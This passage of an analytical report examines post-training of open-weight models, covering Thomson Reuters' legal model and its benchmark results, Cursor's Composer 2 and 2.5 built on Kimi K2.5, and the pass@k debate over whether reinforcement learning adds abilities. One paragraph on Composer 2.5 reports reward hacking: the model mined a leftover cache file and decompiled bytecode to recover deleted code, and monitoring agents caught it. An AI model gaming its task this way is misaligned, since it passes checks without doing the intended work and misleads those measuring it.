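sᵢ = [π_new(yᵢ|x) / π_old(yᵢ|x)]^(1/|yᵢ|)

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout yᵢ. This is the average change per token, so a long answer doesn't produce an extreme ratio merely because it is long.

A judge model may give the same answer a different mark each time, and the algorithm cannot distinguish such noise from a real difference in quality. Chen and colleagues had judges mark the same answers repeatedly and calculated

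SNR² = V_group / V_judge − 1

Here V_group is the variance of marks among different answers to one question, and V_judge is the variance of the judge's repeated marks for the same answer. If V_group is 0.05 and V_judge is 0.04, SNR² is 0.25, and most of the apparent difference between answers is noise. The team rejected judges like this before devoting computation to them, then checked the rest against experts' opinions.

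The first part of reinforcement learning used short tasks, such as writing one section of a workflow or summarising a document. In the second part, the model carried out whole research projects. It searched legal databases, read the results and wrote a report with citations, for which it received a single overall reward.

### The final run and the $40 million

The chip counts and durations that Chen and colleagues publish make it possible to check the cost of the larger model's final run:

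| Stage | B200 chips | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 36,300 |
| DPO, two rounds | 64 | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, short tasks | 240 | 2.7 | 15,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, whole projects | 256 | 5.7 | 35,100 |
| **Total** | | **20.9** | **87,800** |

The durations add up to the three weeks the company reports. Reinforcement learning accounts for 57 per cent of the GPU-hours, including the chips that ran the judges. The stated cost of under $450,000 holds if a B200 costs no more than $5.12 an hour. If Thomson Reuters paid for all 368 chips throughout the three weeks, the price would have to be below $2.43 an hour.

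Based on the chips' peak speeds, 87,800 B200-hours are equivalent to about 200,000 hours on DeepSeek's H800s, somewhat more than R1's added training took. The published total of 4.6 × 10²³ operations is less reliable. Its figure for continued pretraining is based on the chips running at 85 per cent of their peak speed. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, applied to 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, gives 2 × 10²² operations for that stage, a twelfth of the published figure for it.

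The project's $40 million total covers staff, computing, outside experts and partner companies. Renting 368 chips for a year at $5.12 an hour each would cost $16.5 million, so most of the money went to things other than chips unless the project ran much longer than a year. Experts wrote or curated more than 11,000 test items for the company's own benchmarks alone. Experiments were also a large expense. To decide how strong continued pretraining should be, the team compared sixteen combinations of learning rate and data volume, merged each resulting model with the original in different proportions, and post-trained the merged models.

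Engineering choices could affect the total cost more than the final run did. Storing data and model files locally avoided an estimated $1.4 million in transfer fees over about six months, three times the computing cost of the final run. The estimate assumes that every worker on every job would otherwise have downloaded its own copy, so the real saving was probably smaller.

Chen and colleagues took only three months to get from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to the finished models, and much of their work is reusable. But some experiments have to be repeated for each new base model. The team searched for the best mixture of DPO data on the 35-billion-parameter model, which took less compute. On the 397-billion-parameter model, that mixture did worse than a hand-picked one, so the team had to continue the search on the larger model. A second generation would therefore cost more than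 $450,000, though probably far less than $40 million.

### Where Thomson improved

Thomson Reuters compared its models with Qwen3.5 and leading competitors in 24 categories. The table shows some of the results, including those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest average.

| Category | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of all 24** | **73.0** | **73.6** | **78.5** | **79.5** |
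| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| All ten legal categories | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| General agent tasks | 85.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 83.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
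| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 78.2 |

Thomson's average is 5.5 points above that of its base. The 24 categories have equal weight, so the 45.8-point rise in political neutrality accounts for 1.9 of those points. That rise is a real change in behaviour that a Western news company has good reason to want, but it is weak evidence of greater ability. The average of the other 23 categories rises by 3.7 points, from 74.0 to 77.7.

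Better scores on long documents add another 0.9 points. Snowdon already had nearly all of that gain after 210 GPU-hours of training on the model's values, which seems unlikely to have taught it to read long documents. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 there, so the larger model's low score of 53.0 probably reflects a fault in how it answered or in how the testers ran it.

The gains in law are more convincing. Thomson's score rose by 15 points on the Harvey benchmark, which tests multi-step legal work, and nearly matched that of Opus 4.8. Its scores rose by about seven points in legal reasoning and seven and a half in legal summarisation. On general agent tasks, including customer service and office work with tools, its score rose by 3.6 points.

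Most of the coding loss comes from Terminal-Bench, where the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3 per cent, or about five of its 89 tasks. This drop had already happened by the Snowdon stage. The score for repairing real software hardly changed. In mathematics, Thomson solved one fewer problem than its base on the 2026 AIME.

The fall in robustness is more worrying for a legal model. The robustness score averages two of the company's own tests. Thomson improved on the one that checks whether a model detects that a question lacks essential facts. The other checks how a model responds when told to draft an argument from an overruled case. The robustness scores imply that Qwen3.5 handled this correctly about 81 per cent of the time and Thomson about 63 per cent.

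### How much came from reinforcement learning

Snowdon's average is only 0.6 points above Qwen3.5's, so most of the 5.5-point gain came later, from some combination of continued pretraining, DPO and reinforcement learning. The published results do not show how much each of these stages contributed.

Only the research reports have scores from immediately before and after reinforcement learning on whole projects. The share of claims supported by the cited sources, with half credit for partial support, rose from 62 to 80 per cent, and coverage of the points experts expected rose from 71 to 79. Under Thomson Reuters's weights, these and two smaller changes add about ten points to the overall research score, though conciseness fell slightly.

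Much of this gain made up for an earlier loss. Qwen3.5 scored 87.3 on legal research before any of the training, the Snowdon stage lowered that to 78.4, and the finished model scored 88.9. Reinforcement learning may have added about ten points in this field, but the whole process added less than two.

Another experiment compared further training with using more computation to answer each question. The original Qwen3.5 wrote three answers to a question and then combined them into a fourth, which raised its average across four groups of tests, mostly legal, from 65.1 to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. The base model therefore achieved most of the benefit of the added training in these tests, at about four times the cost per question. Training once is still cheaper for a company that answers millions of questions.

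The comparison also shows how uncertain small differences are. It puts Qwen3.5's factuality score at 71.6, two points below Thomson's, but the main results put it at 76.2, well above Thomson's.

### What outside tests and experts found

Thomson Reuters chose the benchmarks and built twenty of them. Chen and colleagues argue that private tests are less likely to leak into a competitor's training data, and that public tests miss much of what lawyers do. Both points are reasonable, but a developer that trains and tests its model for the same kind of work will naturally find it strong there. In a separate comparison on seven legal benchmarks that the paper describes as public, Thomson's average rose from 63.2 to 69.6. Thomson Reuters created two of the seven. On the other five, the average rose by 4.9 points, and the Harvey benchmark accounted for three of those points.

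Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran Thomson on legal research, tax and finance benchmarks. Thomson scored 73.4 per cent in legal research, 44.0 in tax and 39.0 in finance, and combining several answers added three to nine points. The paper does not compare these scores with Qwen3.5's, so they show how well Thomson performs but not whether training improved it.

Thirty-five attorney editors also compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on 3,035 questions they had written, without knowing which system had produced which answer. They preferred Thomson in 53 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the competitor, and the competitor in 29 to 33 per cent. Thomson's lead was larger on legal questions, where the editors found its answers more complete and more useful, but about equally sound legally. On general questions, Thomson was nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra,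 winning 43 per cent to 40, and the editors rated Thomson's answers clearly less useful.

In this study, Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other systems had only the open web. How much the databases helped is unclear. On legal questions, the experts preferred the full system to a version with only news search by 57 per cent to 24, but they split almost evenly, 41 per cent to 40, between the full system and a version with no tools. The study did not include Qwen3.5 with the same tools, so it cannot show how much the training contributed.

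### Seven months of progress

The claim that Thomson bridged up to seven months depends on two dates. Chen and colleagues consider Qwen3.5 broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025, and Thomson's average is higher than those of Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, both from June 2026.

The starting date is an assumption, because none of the November models appears in the comparison. The finishing date is generous to Thomson, because Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's best model, and Opus 4.8 was ahead of Thomson even though Opus had its reasoning switched off. Thomson also finished ahead of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, but GPT-5.5 had its reasoning switched off too.

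A bigger difficulty is that newer models do not always have higher averages. DeepSeek-V4 Pro came out in April 2026 and scored 71.9, below the unmodified Qwen3.5. By the same reasoning, Qwen3.5 had already bridged a five-month gap before Thomson Reuters did any training. The political neutrality category also affects the ranking. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is 2.8 points behind Thomson in the full average, but only 0.1 behind without that category.

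Thomson reached the level of mid-2026 models in law. Its average across the ten legal categories matched that of Opus 4.8 and was slightly above GLM-5.2's. Outside long documents, its general ability stayed close to that of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It averaged 76.9 in the other eight general categories, compared with 76.0 for Qwen3.5 and about 79 for Opus 4.8. A few hundred chips, a strong base and a large collection of expert material were enough to make a model competitive in the fields its owner cared about.

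## Composer 2 and 2.5: post-training that cost more than the base

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, also started from a Chinese open-weight model, but then used several times as much compute as the model's developer had. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a software-engineering model built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 followed in May from the same starting point. Both came close to the best coding models of the time. They are strong evidence that added training can greatly improve an open-weight base in one field, but also against the premise that such training takes little compute.

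Cursor did not name the base model at launch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Moonshot's connection to the model became public only after Moonshot employees examined it. Moonshot welcomed the project anyway. Its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts open models.

### Choosing the base

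*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) compares three open-weight candidates on three tests. FreshBench tests knowledge of software libraries that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. In the state-tracking test, a model reconstructs a file after many edits and is scored on how far its result is from the correct text. The third test measures how badly the model predicts Cursor's private code.

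| Base | FreshBench (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, because its results were strong overall and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. The researchers deliberately ignored scores on coding-agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change them drastically. They looked instead for knowledge and memory, which are harder to add later.

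### Continued pretraining and the loss experiment

Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. Most of this stage used sequences of 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase at 256,000 and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The loss on Cursor's own code fell log-linearly, so each equal reduction required multiplying the total amount of training by the same factor.

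The researchers used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller Alibaba coding model, to test whether a lower loss helps reinforcement learning. They continued its pretraining with three amounts of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then gave each of the three models the same small round of fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. Models with a lower loss after fine-tuning had a higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

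This is useful evidence that the same reinforcement learning achieves more on a better base, but it consists of only three data points from one small model. Controlled studies of base quality test the link more fully. The researchers compared rewards at a fixed step, so the better-trained models may only have learned faster, without being able to reach a higher reward. The result also can't be used to rank bases from different families by their loss. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 even though DeepSeek V3.2's loss on Cursor's code was 15 per cent lower.

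### Reinforcement learning in copies of the product

Cursor trained Composer 2 on tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features. The model had the same tools it would later have inside Cursor, which let it read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, with a full development environment and, where needed, a browser. Cursor also ran a copy of its production servers so that tools like code search behaved as they do for customers. Each of its computing clusters for these environments can manage hundreds of thousands of them and start more than 500 per second. Copying the method therefore requires a lot of ordinary computing power as well as AI chips.

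The AI chips don't all have to be in one place, which could help an operator whose chips are spread over several sites. After every training step, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the model's weights, a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes from ordinary cloud storage and kept generating rollouts.

The learning algorithm resembles DeepSeek's GRPO, but it does not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rollouts solve a problem, and seven earn a reward of 1 while the eighth earns 0.98 because it was slightly too long, GRPO would give the eighth an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure. Without the division, its advantage is −0.0175, whereas a lone failure would get −0.875.

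Cursor also subtracted a penalty for effort from the reward:

C(x) = [ (1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1 ] / [ k(1 − q) ]

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen for illustration, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to finish easy requests quickly, while putting little pressure on it to cut long investigations short.

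Long tasks can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. Composer 2 learned to write a summary of its progress and continue from it. The final reward applied to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training discouraged summaries that lost something important.

During the run, both the average score and the best-of-k score (the best of several attempts at a task) rose on held-out problems. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, suggests that the model was learning new solutions, not just producing ones it already knew more often. This matters to the dispute over pass@k because some researchers have found that reinforcement learning raises the average while leaving the best of many attempts unchanged. But Cursor's curves are weaker evidence than they look, because Kimi K2.5 had not been trained to use Cursor's tools, and learning to do so would raise both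 scores.

### Composer 2 against its rivals

Cursor tested Composer 2 on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and on two public ones, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs from open-source projects in several programming languages. Where the table gives two scores, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second from the model's developer. The exception is Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where the first score comes from the official leaderboard.

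| Model (scores in per cent) | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 36.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 47.9 | 65.9 | 44.2 |
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
| GLM-5 | 59.6 / 56.2 | 66.9 / 73.3 | 42.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.8 / 77.3 | 74.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.5 / 75.1 | 76.8 | 63.9 |

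Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench and came within three points of GPT-5.4. It was a little further behind on the public tests, especially if the developers' own Terminal-Bench scores are the fair comparison.

The gain over the base varies even more. It is 25 points on CursorBench and 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual it is nearly nine points by Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5, but less than one by Moonshot's.

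Cursor has good reasons to use a private benchmark. The tasks come from its engineers' real sessions and typically require changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in the SWE-bench tests, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. But Composer 2 had trained in the environment used for the benchmark, on tasks that Cursor chose to resemble its customers' work, and rival models had not. The 25-point gain therefore shows how much a model can improve at the job it is trained for, but is a poor guide to how much Composer 2 improved at programming in general.

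### Composer 2.5

Cursor made Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, mainly by training it on harder tasks. Cursor explains in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that during reinforcement learning the model comes to solve most of its training problems, which leaves it little to learn from. The company therefore used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

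The harder tasks also led to more elaborate reward hacking. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents, which add to the expense of large-scale reinforcement learning.

A second change gave the model feedback on individual mistakes, because one reward for a rollout of several hundred thousand tokens gives almost no information about any single mistake. If the model called a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recalculated the model's probabilities. It then trained the model, without the reminder, towards those improved probabilities. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the reminder.

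| Test (scores in per cent) | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

(The newer CursorBench is harder, which is why Composer 2's score is lower than in March.)

Artificial Analysis found much the same. On its Coding Agent Index, which combines three benchmarks, Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Those two models ran in their makers' own tools at very high effort. Composer 2.5 beat both when they ran in Cursor's command-line tool. An average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

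Composer 2.5 was therefore near the frontier in coding in May 2026, by an outside test as well as Cursor's own. These tests cover only coding. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* reports that Cursor chose to specialise because it reasoned that a model's weights have finite capacity and that software engineering should have all of it. By July, Cursor was listing Anthropic's Fable 5 at 72.9 per cent on CursorBench 3.1, almost ten points ahead of Composer 2.5, although Fable 5 cost $18.02 a task and Composer $0.55.

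### What "85% of its compute" amounts to

Cursor states that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. That leaves 15 per cent for the base, so the added training used about 5.7 times as much compute as the base. The Decoder reported that Cursor's Lee Robinson had put the base's share of Composer 2's compute at roughly a quarter, which means the added training used about three times as much as the base. DeepSeek-R1's base, by contrast, used 19 times as much compute as its added training.

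Cursor has not published the amount in operations or GPU-hours, but Moonshot's token counts allow an estimate. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, gives about 15 trillion tokens of text and images for the continued pretraining that turned an earlier model, Kimi K2, into K2.5. Moonshot had pretrained Kimi K2 itself on about 15.5 trillion. With 32 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb for training computation gives

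6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

for the 15 trillion tokens alone, and 5.9 × 10²⁴ for all 30.5 trillion. Multiplying by 5.7 gives Cursor's addition. The last two columns assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for a B300.

| What counts as the base | Base (operations) | Cursor's addition (operations) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 1,000 B300s |
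|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5's continued pretraining only | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 together | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |

The second row is the more natural reading, because the weights Cursor downloaded contain all of that training. On B300s, the two rows come to roughly five and ten million GPU-hours, or about 60 and 120 times the GPU-hours in Thomson's final run. At $5 an hour, they would cost about $25 million and $50 million.

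Reinforcement learning seldom keeps chips at 40 per cent of their peak, because generating rollouts uses them inefficiently. The real training time could therefore be much longer than estimated. Cursor trained partly in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster and would shorten the time. The base's compute should include Moonshot's own post-training of K2.5, which the token counts leave out.

The largest uncertainty is what the 85 per cent measures. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* calls it a share of the compute budget, which could mean operations, GPU-hours or money. Moonshot trained on H800s, according to Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5*, while Cursor used Blackwell chips, which do more than twice as many operations per hour. If the 85 per cent refers to GPU-hours, Cursor's additional training used about 13 times as many operations as training the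 base model, and the 1.3 to 2.7 years in the table apply to B300s instead of H100s. It is also unclear whether the figure includes experiments and failed runs.

Under any of these readings, the added training would have taken a thousand chips many months, but Cursor released Composer 2.5 about two months after Composer 2. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had become Cursor's partner in April, wrote that Composer 2.5 was partly trained on SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. Cursor puts Colossus 2 at a million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed above, all of Colossus 2 could do the added training in a day or less.

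### From Composer to Grok

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. In June, its chief executive Michael Truell said at a company conference that the model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and that its pretraining used over 100,000 chips, according to the Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* adds that the model would not be built on an open-source base and would handle tasks beyond coding.

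Three weeks later, on 8 July, the two companies released Grok 4.5, which fits that description. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a jointly trained model that learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents work together, and from a wider range of subjects than Composer did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk called it "Opus-class". Its CursorBench results are unreliable. The benchmark is private, but Cursor owns it and also helped train the model, and the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code.

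SpaceX later completed its purchase of Cursor, and by mid-November 2026 the partnership had released Grok 4.7. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the new version came from a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run on tasks that take many hours. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 per cent on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 41.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 37.6, nearly double its predecessor's 20.3 but below Fable 5.1's 57.9.

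In July, Cursor promised more models of Composer's size. By 4 November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, included Grok but no longer Composer.

### Why Cursor stopped using an open base

One explanation is that Kimi K2.5 had become the limiting factor. Cursor's loss experiment implies that a better base would have made its reinforcement learning more productive. Composer's history also supports this explanation. For Composer 1.5, Cursor increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold, and the CursorBench score rose by six points. Composer 2 added continued pretraining on Kimi K2.5, and the score rose by 17 points. Composer 2 also had more reinforcement learning, so the base can't explain the whole gain. Truell told the June conference that scale was the only lasting advantage left, and the company has since moved to a larger base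 again with Grok 4.7.

The other explanation is that Cursor got access to far more computing power. When the partnership began in April, Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". A month later, Composer 2.5 gained 11 points on CursorBench and nearly eight on Terminal-Bench, starting from the same downloaded checkpoint. Gains that large mean the base has not reached its limit in coding, although they required harder tasks and much more computing power.

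The second explanation fits the order of events better, and the 85 per cent figure helps to explain why more compute led to pretraining and not just to another Composer. A free base saved Cursor at most 15 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute. In a project ten times as large, the same base would save at most 1.5 per cent, so a developer could choose its own architecture, size and data for little extra compute. A free base matters much more to an operator with a few hundred chips. If its post-training is as small as R1's, the download supplies 95 per cent of the compute in the finished model, and without it the operator would have only the remaining 5 per cent.

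## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks

R1 and Composer 2.5 scored far higher than the models they started from. A higher score may mean that the trained model solves problems its base model could not, or that it reliably solves problems its base model solved only occasionally. In the second case, the downloaded model limits what a small operator can achieve with reinforcement learning. Researchers have argued over which explanation is right since April 2025, mostly by comparing how models do when they get many attempts at each problem.

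### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers let the model make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 78 per cent. Putting the observed success rate of 20 per cent into the first formula would give only 67 per cent. That shortcut is too low on average, whereas the second formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean over its problems.

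Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and after training it solves each of 70 in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base, pass@k (per cent) | Trained model, pass@k (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 63.0 |
| 16 | 27.6 | 70.0 |
| 60 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| 256 | 99.4 | 70.0 |

The trained model is about thirty times better than the base model for a user who wants one answer. But the base model can solve almost every problem within 256 attempts, including 30 that the trained model no longer solves.

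### The case that training only sharpens the base

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. The paper was runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B to versions that another project had trained using GRPO, the algorithm behind R1. They gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They also tested trained models on programming and questions about images.

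The trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and also fell behind as k grew.

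Yue and colleagues also followed their own GRPO run, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and testing it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

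By the end, the model could reach about 43 fewer of the new problems than the base model could. Most of that loss came after step 150, when the model already had four-fifths of its pass@1 gain on those problems. Stopping there would have saved two-thirds of the computation and kept nearly all of the base model's range.

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give correct answers the base model could already produce, but adds no new way of reasoning.

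By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored well above its Qwen2.5-Math base at every k, so training on the teacher's examples had let it solve problems the base could not. Alibaba likewise found that distillation raised pass@64 on the AIME, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

Yue and colleagues did relatively little training. Each step used eight attempts at each of 128 problems, so 450 steps came to about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. They leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

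### Right answers by luck

A model that makes hundreds of attempts can also hit the right answer through guessing or faulty reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that picked answers at random would have a pass@256 of 23 per cent and a pass@1024 of 64 per cent. Guessing helps the base model more because its answers are more varied. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that reinforcement learning made final answers more concentrated in every comparison they ran, so a trained model that is wrong tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

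To test this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand. Among the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning. On the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six.

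The hand check shows that the base model really can solve hard problems, but a lead of one problem is too small to show that it can solve more of them than the trained model. The curves also crossed in programming, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies that grade the reasoning as well as the answer and reach more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

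### Why training misses the hardest problems

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p and each group has G rollouts, the fraction of groups that contain at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

For p = 0.0001 and G = 16, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or 0.16 per cent. That is about one group in 625, and the rest contribute nothing.

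| Success rate per attempt, p | pass@256 (per cent) | Groups of 16 with a success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 92.4 | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100 | 81.5 |

Running 10,000 rollouts on a single problem to get one success would have cost DeepSeek about $400, at R1-Zero's four cents per rollout. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 needed almost three minutes of GPU time per rollout, so the same number would have taken nearly 500 GPU-hours. In practice, a run never gives one problem that many attempts. If DeepSeek had spread R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts evenly over its 88,000 questions, each would have had about 60, and a problem the model solves once in 10,000 attempts would have had a 0.6 per cent chance of being solved even once.

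This calculation holds p fixed, but p changes during training. Practice on easier problems can teach the model a step that a harder problem needs, and the model may then start to solve the harder problem occasionally. The main replies to Yue and colleagues all rely on some way of raising p from near zero to a level where training can raise it further.

### Training for longer

In ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Nvidia trained the smallest R1 distillation, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for thousands of steps. To keep the model's attempts varied, Nvidia used measures including a penalty for drifting from a reference copy and regular resets of that copy. Nvidia reported that long training let the model solve problems the original could not, especially logic puzzles on which the original had done badly.

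Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the claim question by question. They gave the second version of the trained model and the starting model at least 1,024 attempts per question, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Of 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, code, logic and factual recall, both models solved 2,388 at least once and neither solved 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

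Chance alone can move a rarely solved question from one group to another, but it would produce about as many gains as losses. The imbalance therefore supports Yue and colleagues, although the 48 gains, 39 of them outside mathematics, show that reinforcement learning can sometimes take a model beyond its base model's limits. On a few puzzle types, the first ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tried.

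The same tests show that training can raise single-attempt scores without widening the range of puzzles a model can solve. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the share solved in a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, although the starting model and the trained one both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 4 to 28 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40 per cent and the trained one 30 per cent.

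A theory from October 2025 tries to explain why some studies find a narrower range after training and others a wider one. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, analyse how training changes the score z that a model gives to each possible next token v. Their rule for the expected change can be rearranged as

Δz(v) = η × π(v) × [A(v) − Ā]

Here η is the learning rate, π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage and Ā is the average advantage. Because of the factor π(v), the probabilities of tokens the model rarely picks hardly change, however large their advantage.

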